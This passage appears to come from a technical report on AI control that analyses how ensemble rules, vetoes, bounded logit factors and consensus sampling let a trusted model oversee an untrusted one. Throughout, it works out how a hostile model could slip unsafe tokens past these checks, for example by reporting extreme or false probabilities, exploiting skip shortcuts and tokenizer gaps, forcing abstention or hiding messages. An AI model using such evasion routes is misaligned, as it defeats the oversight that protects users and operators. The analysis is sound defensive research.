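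The time each comparison takes matters more than the speed of the trusted model. If comparison time rises from 5 to 50 ms, the totals become 60 seconds for bytes, 15 for tokens and 6.3 for spans. SweetSpan's measurements show the same pattern, as its method would add about 10 seconds over 200 tokens with one-word spans and 1 second with 16-word spans. The 24-second total for bytes at 5 ms may be too low, since 800 bytes would take 47 seconds at the 17 bytes per second that Chijiwa and colleagues measured.

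### Combining only at selected positions

Yun and colleagues save time by combining the models only where it seems useful. In their method, SAFE, the best-performing model drafts five tokens at a time for the others to check. The software then looks for the first token that meets two conditions:

1. The token before it ends at a boundary in every model's tokenization.
2. The models don't already agree on it sufficiently.

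At that token, the software combines the distributions and replaces the token with the most probable one. The first model then continues from there.

Combining the models' outputs less often gave better results and was faster. The table shows results for InternLM3 and Qwen2.5, combined using the UniTE method.

| System | Mathematics | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Better model alone | 74.8 | 76.9 |
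| Combined at every token | 59.6 | 73.4 |
| Combined by SAFE | 77.4 | 77.8 |
| Share of tokens SAFE combined | 3.8% | 12.6% |

Combining at every token caused many errors like the one with "Sofia", and SAFE avoided most of them. For answers of several hundred tokens, SAFE ran at about the speed of a single model.

### What happens at the skipped positions

SAFE left about 96 percent of the tokens in the mathematics answers as the drafting model had written them. In oversight, the drafting model would usually be the untrusted one, so it matters why SAFE leaves each of those tokens unchanged.

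Many skips are harmless because SAFE leaves a token alone if every other model also ranks it first. In a pair, this means the trusted model would have chosen the same token. The trusted model has also processed the position, so its probability for the token is available.

SAFE also skips a token if its average probability exceeds one half, a shortcut that an untrusted drafter could exploit by reporting a probability near one. Yun and colleagues prove that their skipping conditions never change the result if the system always takes the token with the highest average probability and the compared tokens correspond. But under a veto, this shortcut would skip the tokens the veto is meant to stop.

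Differences between tokenizers can hide disagreements between models. If the trusted model's tokenizer splits "doctor" into "do" and "ctor", SAFE, like UniTE, judges the word by the trusted model's probability for "do" alone and never checks "ctor". It therefore counts the models as agreeing even if the trusted model expected "donkey".

In the opposite case, the untrusted model can finish a word by itself. Suppose the models jointly choose the token "Inc", and the trusted model has single tokens for both "Incorrect" and "Inconclusive". SAFE does not combine the models in the middle of a word that the trusted model would write as one token, so the untrusted model alone determines which of the two words appears. This could matter a great deal if the text is a verdict on someone's work.

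An operator can close both gaps with little loss of speed because the trusted model already reads all the drafted text. The software can hold each word back until it is complete, then multiply the trusted model's probabilities for its pieces to get a probability for the whole word. It skips further work only if that probability is high enough, whatever the untrusted model reports. More positions would fail this test than fail SAFE's, particularly if the trusted model is much weaker, so SAFE's published speed is an upper limit for such a system.

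## Averaging and multiplying the models' probabilities

Once both models' predictions are in a common unit, the software needs a rule for combining each candidate's two probabilities. Most of the ensembles described so far average them, and Chijiwa and colleagues also tried multiplying them. The choice affects accuracy, but for oversight, how the rule handles complete disagreement between the two models matters more.

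### One formula for several rules

In *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*, Chan, Liu and colleagues treat the common rules as cases of the generalized mean. For a candidate y, which may be a token, a byte or a complete text, the combined probability is

q(y) = (w₁ × p₁(y)^τ + w₂ × p₂(y)^τ)^(1/τ) / Z.

Here p₁ and p₂ are the models' probabilities, the weights w₁ and w₂ sum to one, and the order τ determines the rule. Z is the sum of all candidates' scores, and dividing by it (renormalisation) makes the results sum to one. The table shows a candidate's score before renormalisation when the weights are equal and the models give it probabilities of 0.8 and 0.02.

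| Order τ | Rule | Score |
|---|---|---|
| −∞ | Minimum | 0.02 |
| −1 | Harmonic mean | 0.039 |
| 0 | Geometric mean, or weighted product | 0.126 |
| 1 | Average, or mixture | 0.41 |
| +∞ | Maximum | 0.8 |

At order 0 and below, a zero probability from either model removes a candidate, while above 0 a candidate needs support from only one model to stay. Yun and colleagues use the geometric mean (order 0) to remove such candidates, because averaging models with different tokenizers often gives a distribution too flat to favour any token clearly. The formula covers only products whose weights sum to one, and so not the plain product p₁ × p₂ that Chijiwa and colleagues used. Before renormalisation, that product is the square of the geometric mean, so it exaggerates the differences between candidates.

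Razafindralambo, Sun and colleagues (2026) proved in *Beyond Mixtures and Products for Ensemble Aggregation* that, with equal weights, only orders from 0 to 1 guarantee that the combined probability of any outcome, including the right one, is at least the geometric mean of the members' probabilities. A generalized mean rises with its order, so at any order from 0 upwards each outcome's score is at least the geometric mean. At orders up to 1, each score is also at most the average of the members' probabilities. Those averages add up to one across all outcomes, so the scores add up to at most one, and dividing them by their total never lowers them.

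Taking the minimum carries no such guarantee. Suppose one model gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 and the wrong answer 0.1, while the other gives them 0.01 and 0.99. The minimums are 0.01 for the right answer and 0.1 for the wrong one. After renormalisation, the right answer has a probability of 0.091, slightly below 0.095, the geometric mean of the two models' probabilities for it.

No order between 0 and 1 is best for every dataset. Razafindralambo and colleagues combined groups of ten neural networks and measured how much probability went to the right label. The best order was 0.3 to 0.5 for images of skin lesions, 0.6 to 1 for film reviews, and 1.2 to 1.6, slightly above this range, for a set of images in 100 categories. *Information from coincidences* (2026) compares the two main rules, the average and the geometric mean, on GPT-2, using three differently worded prompts for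 each question. The geometric mean predicted the next token better for colours and chemical symbols, and the average did better for capitals and arithmetic. On capitals, one prompt was much better worded than the other two, and the average kept more of that prompt's advantage.

### Single steps or whole texts

The software can average or multiply the models' probabilities at every step or for complete texts, and the results can differ greatly. Chan and colleagues showed this by giving GPT-2 the prompts "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is". Multiplying the probabilities from the two prompts should favour people who are both physicists and authors.

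They generated 200 completions and scored each in two ways. The per-step score multiplies the two next-token probabilities and renormalises at every token. The whole-text score multiplies the probabilities of the complete text and renormalises once. For comparison, they computed GPT-2's probability for each completion after "My favorite physicist and author is". The whole-text scores correlated with this probability at 0.958, and the per-step scores at 0.090. The per-step method gave too much probability to "a great guy." and too little to "Carl Sagan."

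A simplified version shows why. Suppose that under each prompt the model starts with "a" 50 percent of the time, with "Carl" 10 percent of the time, and otherwise with a name that fits only that prompt. After "Carl" it always writes "Sagan". After "a" it writes "great" 1 percent of the time. Otherwise it writes "theorist" under one prompt and "novelist" under the other.

At the first step, the products are 0.25 for "a" and 0.01 for "Carl", so the per-step method chooses "a" 96 percent of the time. After "a", only "great" has a nonzero probability under both prompts, so renormalisation raises its product from 0.0001 to 1. Over the whole text, the product is 0.005 × 0.005, or 0.000025, for "a great" and 0.01 for "Carl Sagan", so the whole-text method chooses "Carl Sagan" 99.75 percent of the time.

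### Sequential Monte Carlo

An exact whole-text combination would require a sum over every possible text. Chan and colleagues approximate it with sequential Monte Carlo, which writes several drafts side by side and keeps a weight for each:

1. The software starts ten empty drafts with equal weights.
2. For each draft, it computes the combined score of every possible next byte and picks a byte at random in proportion to the scores.
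3. It multiplies the draft's weight by the total of those scores before renormalisation. Under a product or a minimum, a low total means that the models disagree about how the draft should continue.
4. If the weights become too uneven, it draws ten new drafts from the current ones in proportion to weight, which tends to copy heavy drafts and drop light ones. It then makes the weights equal again.
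5. When all the drafts have ended, it picks one in proportion to its weight.

If the models share a tokenizer, the method works in tokens instead of bytes. In the simplified example, a draft that began "a great" would have its weight multiplied by 0.0001 at the second step, and one that began "Carl Sagan" would keep its weight. The method approaches the exact whole-text combination as the number of drafts grows. With only ten drafts, about two runs in three would contain none beginning with "Carl", so the method would have no better draft to switch to.

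Chan and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter Microsoft model, on five tasks. Most tests combined one model's predictions under two prompts. The table shows Llama's results as the percentage of probability placed on correct answers.

| Task | Better prompt alone | Minimum | Product | Average | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting words | 37.1 | 43.2 | 41.2 | 37.5 | 35.3 |
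| Writing database queries | 36.9 | 42.4 | 41.9 | 39.3 | 38.1 |
| Writing structured data (JSON) | 86.1 | 89.7 | 88.9 | 86.9 | 85.1 |
| Grade-school mathematics | 73.6 | 76.5 | 78.1 | 73.4 | 73.4 |
| Multiple-choice exams (MMLU) | 58.3 | 57.2 | 54.5 | 49.7 | 46.8 |

The minimum and the product beat the average on every task, though on MMLU no rule scored as high as the better prompt alone. Combining different models gave similar results. Llama and Phi, combined byte by byte, scored 44.2 on word sorting with the product and 33.6 with the average, compared with 37.1 for Llama alone. The gains came mostly from questions on which both ensemble members had moderate success. When one prompt was much worse than the other, combining the two could lower the score. Qwen scored 84.8 on grade-school mathematics with its better prompt and 77.2 with the product of the two.

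The tests measure different things, which is why these results seem to contradict the finding that the minimum is unreliable. Razafindralambo and colleagues use a measure on which a rule scores very badly whenever the right label gets almost no probability. Chan and colleagues count correct answers, so a rule scores higher by removing text to which either member gives a low probability, even if it sometimes removes a good answer too.

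Sequential Monte Carlo is too slow for real-time oversight when the models have different tokenizers. Llama alone took 0.33 seconds per JSON problem, combining two prompts at each step took 1.9 seconds, and ten drafts took 4.6 seconds. At the byte level, ten drafts took 76 to 155 seconds. The system also can't release any text early, because the draft containing that text may later lose weight and be eliminated.

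### Averaging as a random choice of writer

Chan and colleagues also prove that averaging the probabilities of whole texts can't improve on the better member's expected accuracy. An average with weights w₁ and w₂ puts this much probability on correct answers:

accuracy = w₁ × accuracy₁ + w₂ × accuracy₂,

which can't exceed the larger of the two accuracies. (Some averages in the table are slightly higher, probably because ten drafts only approximate the combination.) The same calculation works for risk. If the untrusted model always writes something harmful, an average with equal weights does so in at least half of all responses. It has the same effect as tossing a coin before each response to decide which model writes it.

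Averaging at every step is equivalent to tossing the coin before every token. Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Ensembling from the Perspective of Mixture Models*, show this in one line. If the software picks model i with probability wᵢ and lets it write the next token, the probability of token y is

w₁p₁(y) + w₂p₂(y),

which is exactly the weighted average. Only the chosen model has to run. When the software next picks the other model, that model reads all the tokens it missed in a single pass. This made generation 1.78 to 2.68 times faster than running every model at every step, with about the same accuracy.

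The speedup reveals a problem for oversight. At the steps where the untrusted model generates the token, the system can skip the trusted model without changing the distribution of the output. The trusted model therefore doesn't check those tokens and only generates some of the others.

The limit on accuracy doesn't apply to per-step averages, because a model can continue or correct what another model started. In Fu and colleagues' tests, two small Qwen models solved 79.8 and 79.4 percent of a set of grade-school mathematics problems alone, and 83.0 percent when they took turns at random. The researchers reported the best of several weightings, which somewhat inflates the result. Hayase and colleagues got similar gains with byte-level averages. But Chijiwa and colleagues point out that choosing a token to which only one model gives a high probability may leave the others continuing a text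 they would not have produced.

Adding models to an average reduces each one's influence but doesn't remove it. *Linear Ensembles Wash Away Watermarks* (Wu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) notes that if only one of N equally weighted models supports a token, the token keeps about 1/N of the probability that model gave it. An untrusted model in a group of ten would still write about one token in ten, and the operator would also need nine trustworthy models.

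Averaging the models' probabilities is equivalent to choosing a model at random at each step only if the system samples from the average. If it always takes the token with the highest average probability, it has to run every model, and a confident model can determine the token in far more than its share of the steps.

### Logit offsets as a weighted product

Some methods steer a model by adding to its raw scores, which are called logits. *DExperts* (2021) uses an expert, which models text with a desired quality such as a positive tone, and an anti-expert, which models text with an undesired quality such as toxicity. If z, z⁺ and z⁻ are the logits of the main model, the expert and the anti-expert, the new logits are

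z + α(z⁺ − z⁻),

where α sets the strength of the correction. Logits are logarithms of probabilities up to a constant, so adding them multiplies the probabilities:

q(y) ∝ p(y) × (p⁺(y) / p⁻(y))^α.

This is a weighted product in which the anti-expert has a negative weight. If the expert gives a token a probability of 0.02 and the anti-expert gives it 0.08, the correction divides the token's score by 4 when α is 1 and by 16 when α is 2.

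Proxy-tuning is the case α = 1, with the small tuned model as the expert and its untuned version as the anti-expert. *Tuning Language Models by Proxy* (2024) introduced the method and applied it to larger Llama 2 models. The combination beat the small tuned model on every measure except ToxiGen, a test for toxic text, where they differed by 0.1 points.

Dividing by a model's probabilities makes a product more volatile, because the result can be very large when the divisor is close to zero. *Information from coincidences* also tested a bare ratio, dividing GPT-2's predictions under one prompt by its predictions under another. This rule had the highest prediction loss on all five tasks, roughly twice that of the other rules.

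*A Survey on Collaborating Small and Large Language Models* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists several safety uses of such combinations. Some methods add a small model's logits to make a large model's output safer or cleaner, and another uses an offset to make a model behave as if it had forgotten certain material. These methods assume that the large model is flawed or badly trained, not hostile. Like proxy-tuning, they don't limit the large model's influence.

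The proxy-tuning paper also gives a reading of its formula that is more useful for oversight, in which the sum starts with the small tuned model and adds the difference between the large and small untuned models. A trusted model could replace the small tuned one, and the untrusted model would then contribute only a factor by which the software multiplies each of the trusted model's probabilities. Unless the software limits that factor, however, rearranging the sum does not change the result.

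### A test with three tokens

Suppose only three tokens are possible at some step, and one of them, x, is unsafe. The trusted model almost never writes x, while the untrusted model almost always does. The table shows the probabilities each rule gives when the models have equal weights.

| | a | b | x (unsafe) | Total before renormalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted model | 0.9 | 0.099 | 0.001 | – |
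| Untrusted model | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.9998 | – |
| Average | 45% | 5% | 50% | 1 |
| Plain product | 8% | 1% | 91% | 0.0011 |
| Geometric mean | 21% | 7% | 71% | 0.044 |
| Minimum | 8% | 8% | 83% | 0.0012 |

Every rule raises x from 0.1 percent to at least 50 percent. The minimum and product rules, which did best in the accuracy tests, do worse here than the averaging rule. If the system always chose the most likely token, it would write x under all four rules.

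Taking the minimum of the models' probabilities still lets the untrusted model make x likely, by giving every other token a very low probability. Before renormalisation, no token's score can exceed the trusted model's probability, so x scores only 0.001. But the untrusted model has reduced the scores of a and b to 0.0001 each, so the three scores add up to 0.0012. Dividing by this total multiplies each score by about 830, which raises x to about 0.83.

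For two models, adding up the lower of the two probabilities for each token gives their overlap, which is the probability they share. A total of 0.0012 means that the models agree on almost nothing, but renormalisation discards this information by making the scores sum to one. A system that could abstain might stop when the total is this low, but these rules always produce a token.

Combining the models' probabilities for whole texts doesn't solve the problem, since a, b and x could be three complete responses. Sequential Monte Carlo does estimate the total over whole texts, so an operator who used it with the minimum of the models' probabilities would get an estimate of their overlap. But the method uses the totals only to compare drafts, so it outputs one even if all of them are harmful.

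The guarantee that Razafindralambo and colleagues proved is a drawback here. At any order from 0 to 1, a token's combined probability is at least the geometric mean of the two models' probabilities. This limits how far one model can lower the probability of a right answer, but it also limits how far the trusted model can lower the probability of x. With these numbers, every such rule gives x at least 3.2 percent, about 32 times what the trusted model gives it.

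### Giving the trusted model more weight

One response is to give the trusted model a weight of 0.9 and the untrusted model a weight of 0.1. With the same reported probabilities, the weighted product assigns x a probability of only 0.5 percent.

That protection fails if the untrusted model reports more extreme numbers. If it lowers a and b from 0.0001 to 10⁻¹⁰ each, x rises to 1.9 percent. At 10⁻²⁰ x reaches 16 percent, and at 10⁻³⁰, 66 percent. Ordinary computer arithmetic can represent numbers this small. For any weight below 1, the untrusted model can push x arbitrarily close to certainty by reporting extreme enough numbers. An operator who tested the rule only on the first set of numbers would probably conclude that it worked.

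A weighted average does limit how much probability the untrusted model can add to a token. With the same weights, x gets at most about 10 percent, because the untrusted model writes only one token in ten. But that is still a hundred times the trusted model's probability for x. To be useful, the limit would have to fall as the trusted model's probability falls, but it stays at about 10 percent even for a token that the trusted model would write once in a billion steps.

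### Limiting the untrusted model's factor

The repair is to let the untrusted model multiply each trusted probability only by a factor between 1/c and c, where the operator chooses c. Write p(y) for the trusted probability and m(y) for the factor. After renormalisation,

q(y) = p(y) × m(y) / Z, where Z = Σ p(y) × m(y).

The trusted probabilities sum to one and no factor is below 1/c, so Z is at least 1/c. The numerator is at most c × p(y). Therefore

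q(y) ≤ c² × p(y).

No token becomes more than c² times as likely as it was under the trusted model, whatever probabilities the untrusted model assigns. One factor of c comes from raising that token and the other from lowering all the other tokens. By the same reasoning, no token becomes less than 1/c² times as likely, so the untrusted model can't eliminate the tokens that were most likely under the trusted model.

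With c = 2, the worst report in the three-token example halves a and b and doubles x. The scores are then 0.45, 0.0495 and 0.002, which gives x a probability of about 0.4 percent. Reporting 10⁻³⁰ for a and b gives the same result.

The limit also restricts good suggestions, because a token's probability can be at most c²p / (c²p + 1 − p), where p is its probability under the trusted model.

| Limit c | Trusted probability 0.1% | Trusted probability 5% | Trusted probability 30% |
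|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (trusted model alone) | 0.1% | 5% | 30% |
| 2 | 0.4% | 17% | 63% |
| 5 | 2.4% | 57% | 91% |
| 10 | 9.1% | 84% | 98% |

With a limit of 2, the untrusted model can decide between tokens that are already plausible under the trusted model, but it can rarely introduce a new one. With a limit of 10, it can usually produce a token to which the trusted model gives 5 percent, and it can produce the unsafe token from the example in about one step in eleven. These figures are for a single step, and the factors can multiply over a long response.

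A similar method already exists in work on privacy. Vinod, Pillutla and Thakurta (2025), in *InvisibleInk*, wanted a model to write realistic texts, such as hospital notes, from real examples without revealing what any one example contained. They run the model without the examples to get public logits and with each example to get private ones. The software then clips the difference to a fixed range:

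new logit = public logit + clip(private logit − public logit),

where clip moves any value below −C up to −C and any value above C down to C. If the trusted model supplies the public logits and the untrusted model the private ones, this is the bounded factor with c = e^C.

Clipping has no effect on tokens where the models differ by less than the limit C. If this holds for every token at a step, the trusted probabilities cancel and the system samples exactly from the untrusted model's distribution. The system therefore keeps the untrusted model's full performance on routine text where the models nearly agree. Lowering C gradually moves the output toward the public model's distribution.

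Vinod and colleagues compare clipping the differences with an earlier method that clips the logits themselves. Over 95 percent of the differences were within about 1, while the raw logits needed a limit of about 8 to avoid much distortion. With a tight limit, the earlier method gave every token nearly equal probability and produced gibberish. *Private PoEtry* (2026) also limits each member of a product, by clipping its log-probabilities. Clipping log-probabilities would also bound an untrusted model's factor, but clipping the difference preserves more of the useful information.

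On hospital notes, texts written with a limit on the real examples' influence scored about 71 to 74 percent for similarity to real notes, compared with 68.6 percent without any examples. Limited influence can improve the output, though the gain here was modest. A pair of models used for oversight would probably reach the limit more often, because two separately trained models usually differ more than one model does under different prompts, which is what Vinod and colleagues compared. Their guarantee covers how much any one example affects the text, so it provides no direct evidence about harmful output.

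The bound depends on how the system picks tokens from the combined distribution. Many systems make likely tokens even more likely by lowering the temperature, the number that divides the logits before sampling. Halving the temperature after combining the models squares the permitted factor, so c = 2 becomes 4 relative to the trusted model at the same temperature.

The bound does not hold if the system always picks the most likely token. The untrusted model can then make the system choose any token whose trusted probability is more than 1/c² times the highest trusted probability. For example, if c = 2 and the trusted model gives one token 0.6 and another 0.2, the untrusted model can make the system choose the second token every time, whereas under sampling the bound limits that token's probability to 50 percent. The operator should therefore sample from the combined distribution and apply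 the limit after any temperature adjustment.

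## Vetoing text the trusted model finds improbable

The most direct way to give the trusted model control is to block every token to which it assigns a low probability, however high the untrusted model's probability for that token. The simplest veto uses a fixed threshold. With a threshold of 5 percent, the software allows only tokens to which the trusted model assigns at least that probability, and the untrusted model selects from them.

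In the three-token example, where the trusted model gives a, b and the unsafe token x probabilities of 0.9, 0.099 and 0.001, this rule always blocks x but doesn't limit the choice between a and b. Suppose the models are writing an access policy for a shared folder, and after "Guests may" the trusted model gives "read" a probability of 0.7, "edit" 0.2 and "delete" 0.06. All three words pass, so the untrusted model can choose "delete" every time.

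The veto passes only tokens to which the trusted model gives a probability of at least t, the threshold. Since no probability can exceed 1, the veto can make a token at most 1/t times as likely as under the trusted model, which is 20 times for a threshold of 0.05 and 1,000 times for 0.001. Raising the threshold lowers this limit but blocks more ordinary text. Before a surname, for example, the trusted model may spread its probability over so many names that no token passes. A threshold of 0.05 also blocks a token to which both models give 3 percent, so the veto changes the text even where the models agree completely.

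Comparing the two models' probabilities avoids this last problem. *CoGate* (2026), a paper on writing secure code, describes a rule from an earlier method, CoSec+. A small model trained on secure code proposes a token, and the software accepts it if the main model's probability for that token is more than 0.3 times the small model's. Otherwise, the software draws a token from the main model. This rule gives the main model the veto, so a hostile main model could reject every secure suggestion.

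Oversight requires swapping the roles, so that the untrusted model proposes each token and the software uses the trusted model's probability, p(y), to accept or reject it. A token y can then appear in two ways. The software may accept it as a proposal, which requires the untrusted model's probability for y to be below p(y)/0.3. Or the software may draw it from the trusted model after rejecting a proposal, which adds at most p(y). The total probability of y is therefore at most (1/0.3 + 1) × p(y), or about 4.3 × p(y), whatever probabilities the untrusted model outputs. In the three-token example, the untrusted model can raise the probability of x from 0.1 percent to at most 0.43 percent.

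### Near access-freeness

The idea of capping every output's probability at a fixed multiple of its probability under another model comes largely from work on copyright. In *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023) wanted a model that could learn from copyrighted works without reproducing them. They call a model near access-free if, for every copyrighted work, its output stays close to that of a safe model trained without access to that work. In the strict version of the definition, being within b bits means that no output is more than 2^b times as likely as under the safe model. This is the risk criterion for an ensemble, with R = 2^b and the trusted model as the safe one.

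A looser version, which He and colleagues mainly use, limits only the average of the logarithm of that ratio. This works well if the ratio is rarely far from its average, but an untrusted model can use the whole limit to raise the probability of one rare token. In the three-token example, limiting the average to 0.1 at a single step (in natural logarithms) still lets the probability of x rise from 0.1 percent to about 3.7 percent.

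Vyas and colleagues build a near access-free model by splitting the training data so that each copyrighted work is in only one half, then training a model on each half. For any given work, the model that never saw it is the safe one. Their first algorithm takes the smaller of the two models' probabilities for each complete output and divides it by Z, the sum of these smaller probabilities over all outputs, so that the results sum to one. Z measures how much the two models overlap. The final probability of any output is at most 1/Z times its probability under either model, including the safe one.

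In their example, each of two models reproduces a different memorised text half the time and otherwise draws from the same harmless distribution. For each memorised text, the smaller of the two models' probabilities is zero, so the combined model produces neither text. The overlap between the models is one half, so each harmless output becomes twice as likely as under either model alone.

This depends on the overlap staying reasonably large. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Cohen, 2025) constructs a case where it is tiny. Each of the two models also stores its training texts under short descriptions of their ideas, and returns the matching text whenever a prompt contains one of these descriptions. If someone asks for rhyming advice about setting out in life, the model trained on Dr. Seuss's *Oh, the Places You'll Go!* returns the book with a probability of 1. The other model may give that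 exact text only a minute probability, but no other text has a nonzero probability under both models, so rescaling raises the book's probability to 1. The theorem of Vyas and colleagues still holds, but only because 1/Z is astronomically large for this prompt, so it no longer protects anyone. An untrusted model can cause the same failure on purpose, which is why the renormalised minimum wrote x 83 percent of the time in the three-token example.

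Their second algorithm is a veto on complete outputs. The software draws an output y from any model, which could be the untrusted one, and accepts it only if its probability is at most 2^b times the safe model's. If not, it draws again. A smoother variant accepts y with a probability of

min(1, 2^b × p(y) / u(y)),

where p is the safe model and u the model that proposed y, so an output just over the limit still has a good chance.

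Both variants keep drawing until they accept something, which has the same effect as rescaling. If the software accepts a share ν of the draws, the limit on the ratio becomes 2^b/ν. Vyas and colleagues suggest setting b at the median of the observed ratios, so that ν is one half and the limit only doubles. But an untrusted model could raise the median and so set its own limit. The operator has to fix b in advance and also restrict the number of draws.

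### Asking for help with the leftover probability

Instead of rescaling, the software can use the missing probability to decide how often to ask a human for help. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes a program that learns to imitate a human demonstrator and asks the demonstrator when it is unsure. The program keeps a large set of candidate models of the demonstrator and weights them by how well they have predicted the demonstrator's past choices. At each step, it considers only the candidates with substantial weight and takes each action with the lowest probability that any of them gives it. These probabilities usually add up to less than one, and with the remaining probability the program asks the demonstrator to act.

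Suppose the true model of the demonstrator is among the candidates and gives an action probability d. The program chooses that action by itself with probability at most d, since it uses the candidates' minimum probability. If it asks for help with probability θ, the demonstrator's own choices add θ × d. The action's total probability is therefore at most (1 + θ) × d, which is never more than 2d.

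The toy example is a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients, who quit if the recommendations no longer seem to fit their tastes. For one possible recommendation, the plausible candidates gave probabilities from 0.11 to 0.44, and the program used the lowest, 0.11. Over 32,768 steps, about 12,300 of which called for a recommendation, the program queried the agent about 487 times on average. No client quit in any of the 20 runs.

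Cohen and colleagues prove that requests for help become rarer over time, and that events that are extremely unlikely with the demonstrator in charge stay unlikely with the program in charge. The second bound is weak because it falls only with a power of the logarithm of the event's original probability. Both results assume that the true model is among the candidates, which the researchers concede is often unrealistic. An oversight pair doesn't need this assumption, because the operator has already decided which model to trust. But nothing makes a hostile model's predictions converge to the trusted model's, so requests for help may never become rare.

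### Consensus sampling

Kalai and colleagues combine a minimum with a fixed number of attempts. Their algorithm, consensus sampling, takes k models, of which at least s are safe, although nobody has to know which ones. It also takes a number of rounds, R. Each round has three steps:

1. The software picks one of the k models at random and draws a complete response y from it.
2. Every model computes its probability for y, and the software sorts these probabilities from lowest to highest.
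3. The software returns y with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest probabilities divided by the average of all k.

If the software has not returned anything after R rounds, it abstains.

Suppose three models, two of them safe, give a short answer probabilities of 0.003, 0.004 and 0.005. The average of the two lowest is 0.0035 and the average of all three is 0.004, so the software accepts the answer 87.5 percent of the time. If the third model had given it 0.9, the average of all three would be about 0.30, and the software would accept the answer only 1.2 percent of the time.

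The proof of the risk bound is short. Write f(y) for the average of all k probabilities and g(y) for the average of the s lowest. The software draws y with a probability of f(y) and accepts it with a probability of g(y)/f(y), so a single round returns y with a probability of exactly g(y). Over R rounds, the total is at most R × g(y). Adding up g(y) over any set of unsafe outputs U gives at most the average risk of any s models, because g always uses the s lowest probabilities. This includes the s safest models, so

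q(U) ≤ R × (average risk of the s safest models).

The same quantities determine the probability of abstention. Let Z be the sum of g(y) over all possible responses, which is the chance that a round returns a response. This chance is the same in every round, so the software abstains with probability (1 − Z)^R. More rounds make abstention less likely but raise the risk bound in proportion.

If most of the models are safe and the safe ones overlap, the others can't force the software to abstain. With three models, two of which are safe and have an overlap of 0.2, Z is at least 0.1 whatever probabilities the third model assigns. After 22 rounds, the software abstains less than 10 percent of the time.

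### One trusted and one untrusted model

An oversight pair is the case k = 2 and s = 1. Each round then returns y with probability min(p(y), u(y)), where p is the trusted model and u is the untrusted one. Z is the overlap between the two models, and the ensemble's risk is at most R times the trusted model's.

The untrusted model can force abstention by leaving almost no overlap. In the three-token example, with a, b and x as complete responses, Z is only 0.0012.

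| Rounds R | Unsafe output x | Output a or b | Abstention | Bound on x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.02% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.2% | 98.8% | 1% |
| 100 | 9.4% | 1.9% | 88.7% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 58% | 12% | 30% | 100% |
| No limit | 83% | 17% | 0% | none |

With one round, the system is no more likely to output x than the trusted model alone, and it almost always abstains. With no limit on rounds, its output follows the renormalised minimum. The number of rounds therefore has to be fixed in advance, because a system that kept trying until it got an answer would lose the guarantee.

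The same difficulty arises when the models are honest but overlap little. If Z is 0.1, reducing abstention to 1 percent takes 44 rounds, and the risk bound rises to 44 times the trusted model's risk.

Consensus sampling assumes that each model's samples follow the probabilities it reports. If an outside company supplied both the text and the probabilities, a hostile model could send a harmful response and report a falsely low probability for it. The software would accept the response because that probability would be close to the trusted model's. To prevent this, the software must draw the tokens itself from the reported distributions.

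The operator can also draw candidates only from the trusted model and accept each one with probability min(1, u(y)/p(y)). A round still returns y with probability min(p(y), u(y)), and a false value of u(y) from the untrusted model can't raise this above p(y). Kalai and colleagues prove a similar equivalence for any number of models, in which the unsafe models only choose among R samples from the safe ones or reject them all. That choice can convey at most log₂(R + 1) bits of hidden information, or about 2.3 bits for R = 4, whereas each 20-digit number in their image test took 67 bits.

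The untrusted model thus picks from the trusted model's R drafts. This helps if the trusted model sometimes writes a good answer that it can't recognise as good, but not if a good answer would never appear among the drafts.

### Answering from the trusted model after abstention

An operator who knows which model to trust can replace each abstention with a fresh answer from that model, so the system always answers. Without this fallback, the system gives a response y with probability at most R × p(y), where p(y) is the trusted model's probability of y. The fallback adds the probability of abstaining times p(y), which is at most p(y). The system's risk is therefore at most R + 1 times the trusted model's.

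In the three-token example with one round, the probability of x rises from 0.1 to 0.2 percent, and a and b keep almost exactly the probabilities the trusted model gave them.

With honest models, the gain depends on how the system uses its permitted factor. Suppose a question has one right and one wrong answer, and the trusted model is right 10 percent of the time and the untrusted model 90 percent, so their overlap is 0.2. With the fallback, the system is right 18 percent of the time after one round and about 34 percent after four. More rounds can't raise this above 50 percent, because consensus sampling treats the two models alike and their probabilities for the two answers are reversed.

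The smoother rule from Vyas and colleagues does better if the software uses it for a single draw. The software draws an answer from the untrusted model and accepts it with probability min(1, c × p(y)/u(y)), where the operator fixes c. If it rejects the answer, it draws one from the trusted model instead. The risk is at most c + 1 times the trusted model's. With c = 4, the system is right 45 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for four rounds of consensus sampling under the same bound of 5. If no answer is more than c times as likely under the untrusted model as under the trusted one, the software accepts every draw, so the system performs as well as the untrusted model.

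This doesn't contradict the proof by Kalai and colleagues that consensus sampling is optimal. They assume that nobody knows which models are safe, so their bound has to hold for every choice of s safe models. The one-sided rule gives no protection if the operator trusts the wrong model, whereas consensus sampling with s = 1 would still be safe if either of the two models were safe.

### The hidden-message test

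The main experiment by Kalai and colleagues hid fictitious credit card numbers in pictures. It used 30 prompts, such as "a lighthouse during a storm", and three image sources, two ordinary and one rigged. The software assumed that two of the three were safe. The last column of the table was calculated from the formula for abstention, not measured in the experiment.

| Method | Rigged images returned | Abstention | Abstention expected from the formula |
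|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average of the sources | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| Consensus sampling, R = 1 | 0% | 37% | 50% |
| R = 2 | 0% | 23% | 25% |
| R = 3 | 0% | 10% | 12.5% |
| R = 4 | 0% | 0% | 6% |

The formula is easy to apply here because both ordinary sources were the same model, Janus-Pro-7B. The rigged source assigned ordinary pictures a probability of zero, so the two lowest probabilities for such a picture were zero and the ordinary model's probability. Their average is half the ordinary model's probability, and summing it over all pictures gives Z = 0.5. The abstention rates are consistent with this value for a sample of 30 prompts, but the zero at R = 4 was partly luck, because the expected number of abstentions there is about two.

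The test, which Kalai and colleagues call a sanity check, confirms that the mechanism works on real image probabilities. It is weak evidence of how often a practical system would abstain, because two separately trained models would overlap much less than two copies of one model, especially on long outputs. A rigged source would also be harder to catch if it hid shorter messages and spread its probability more widely, because it would look more like the other sources.

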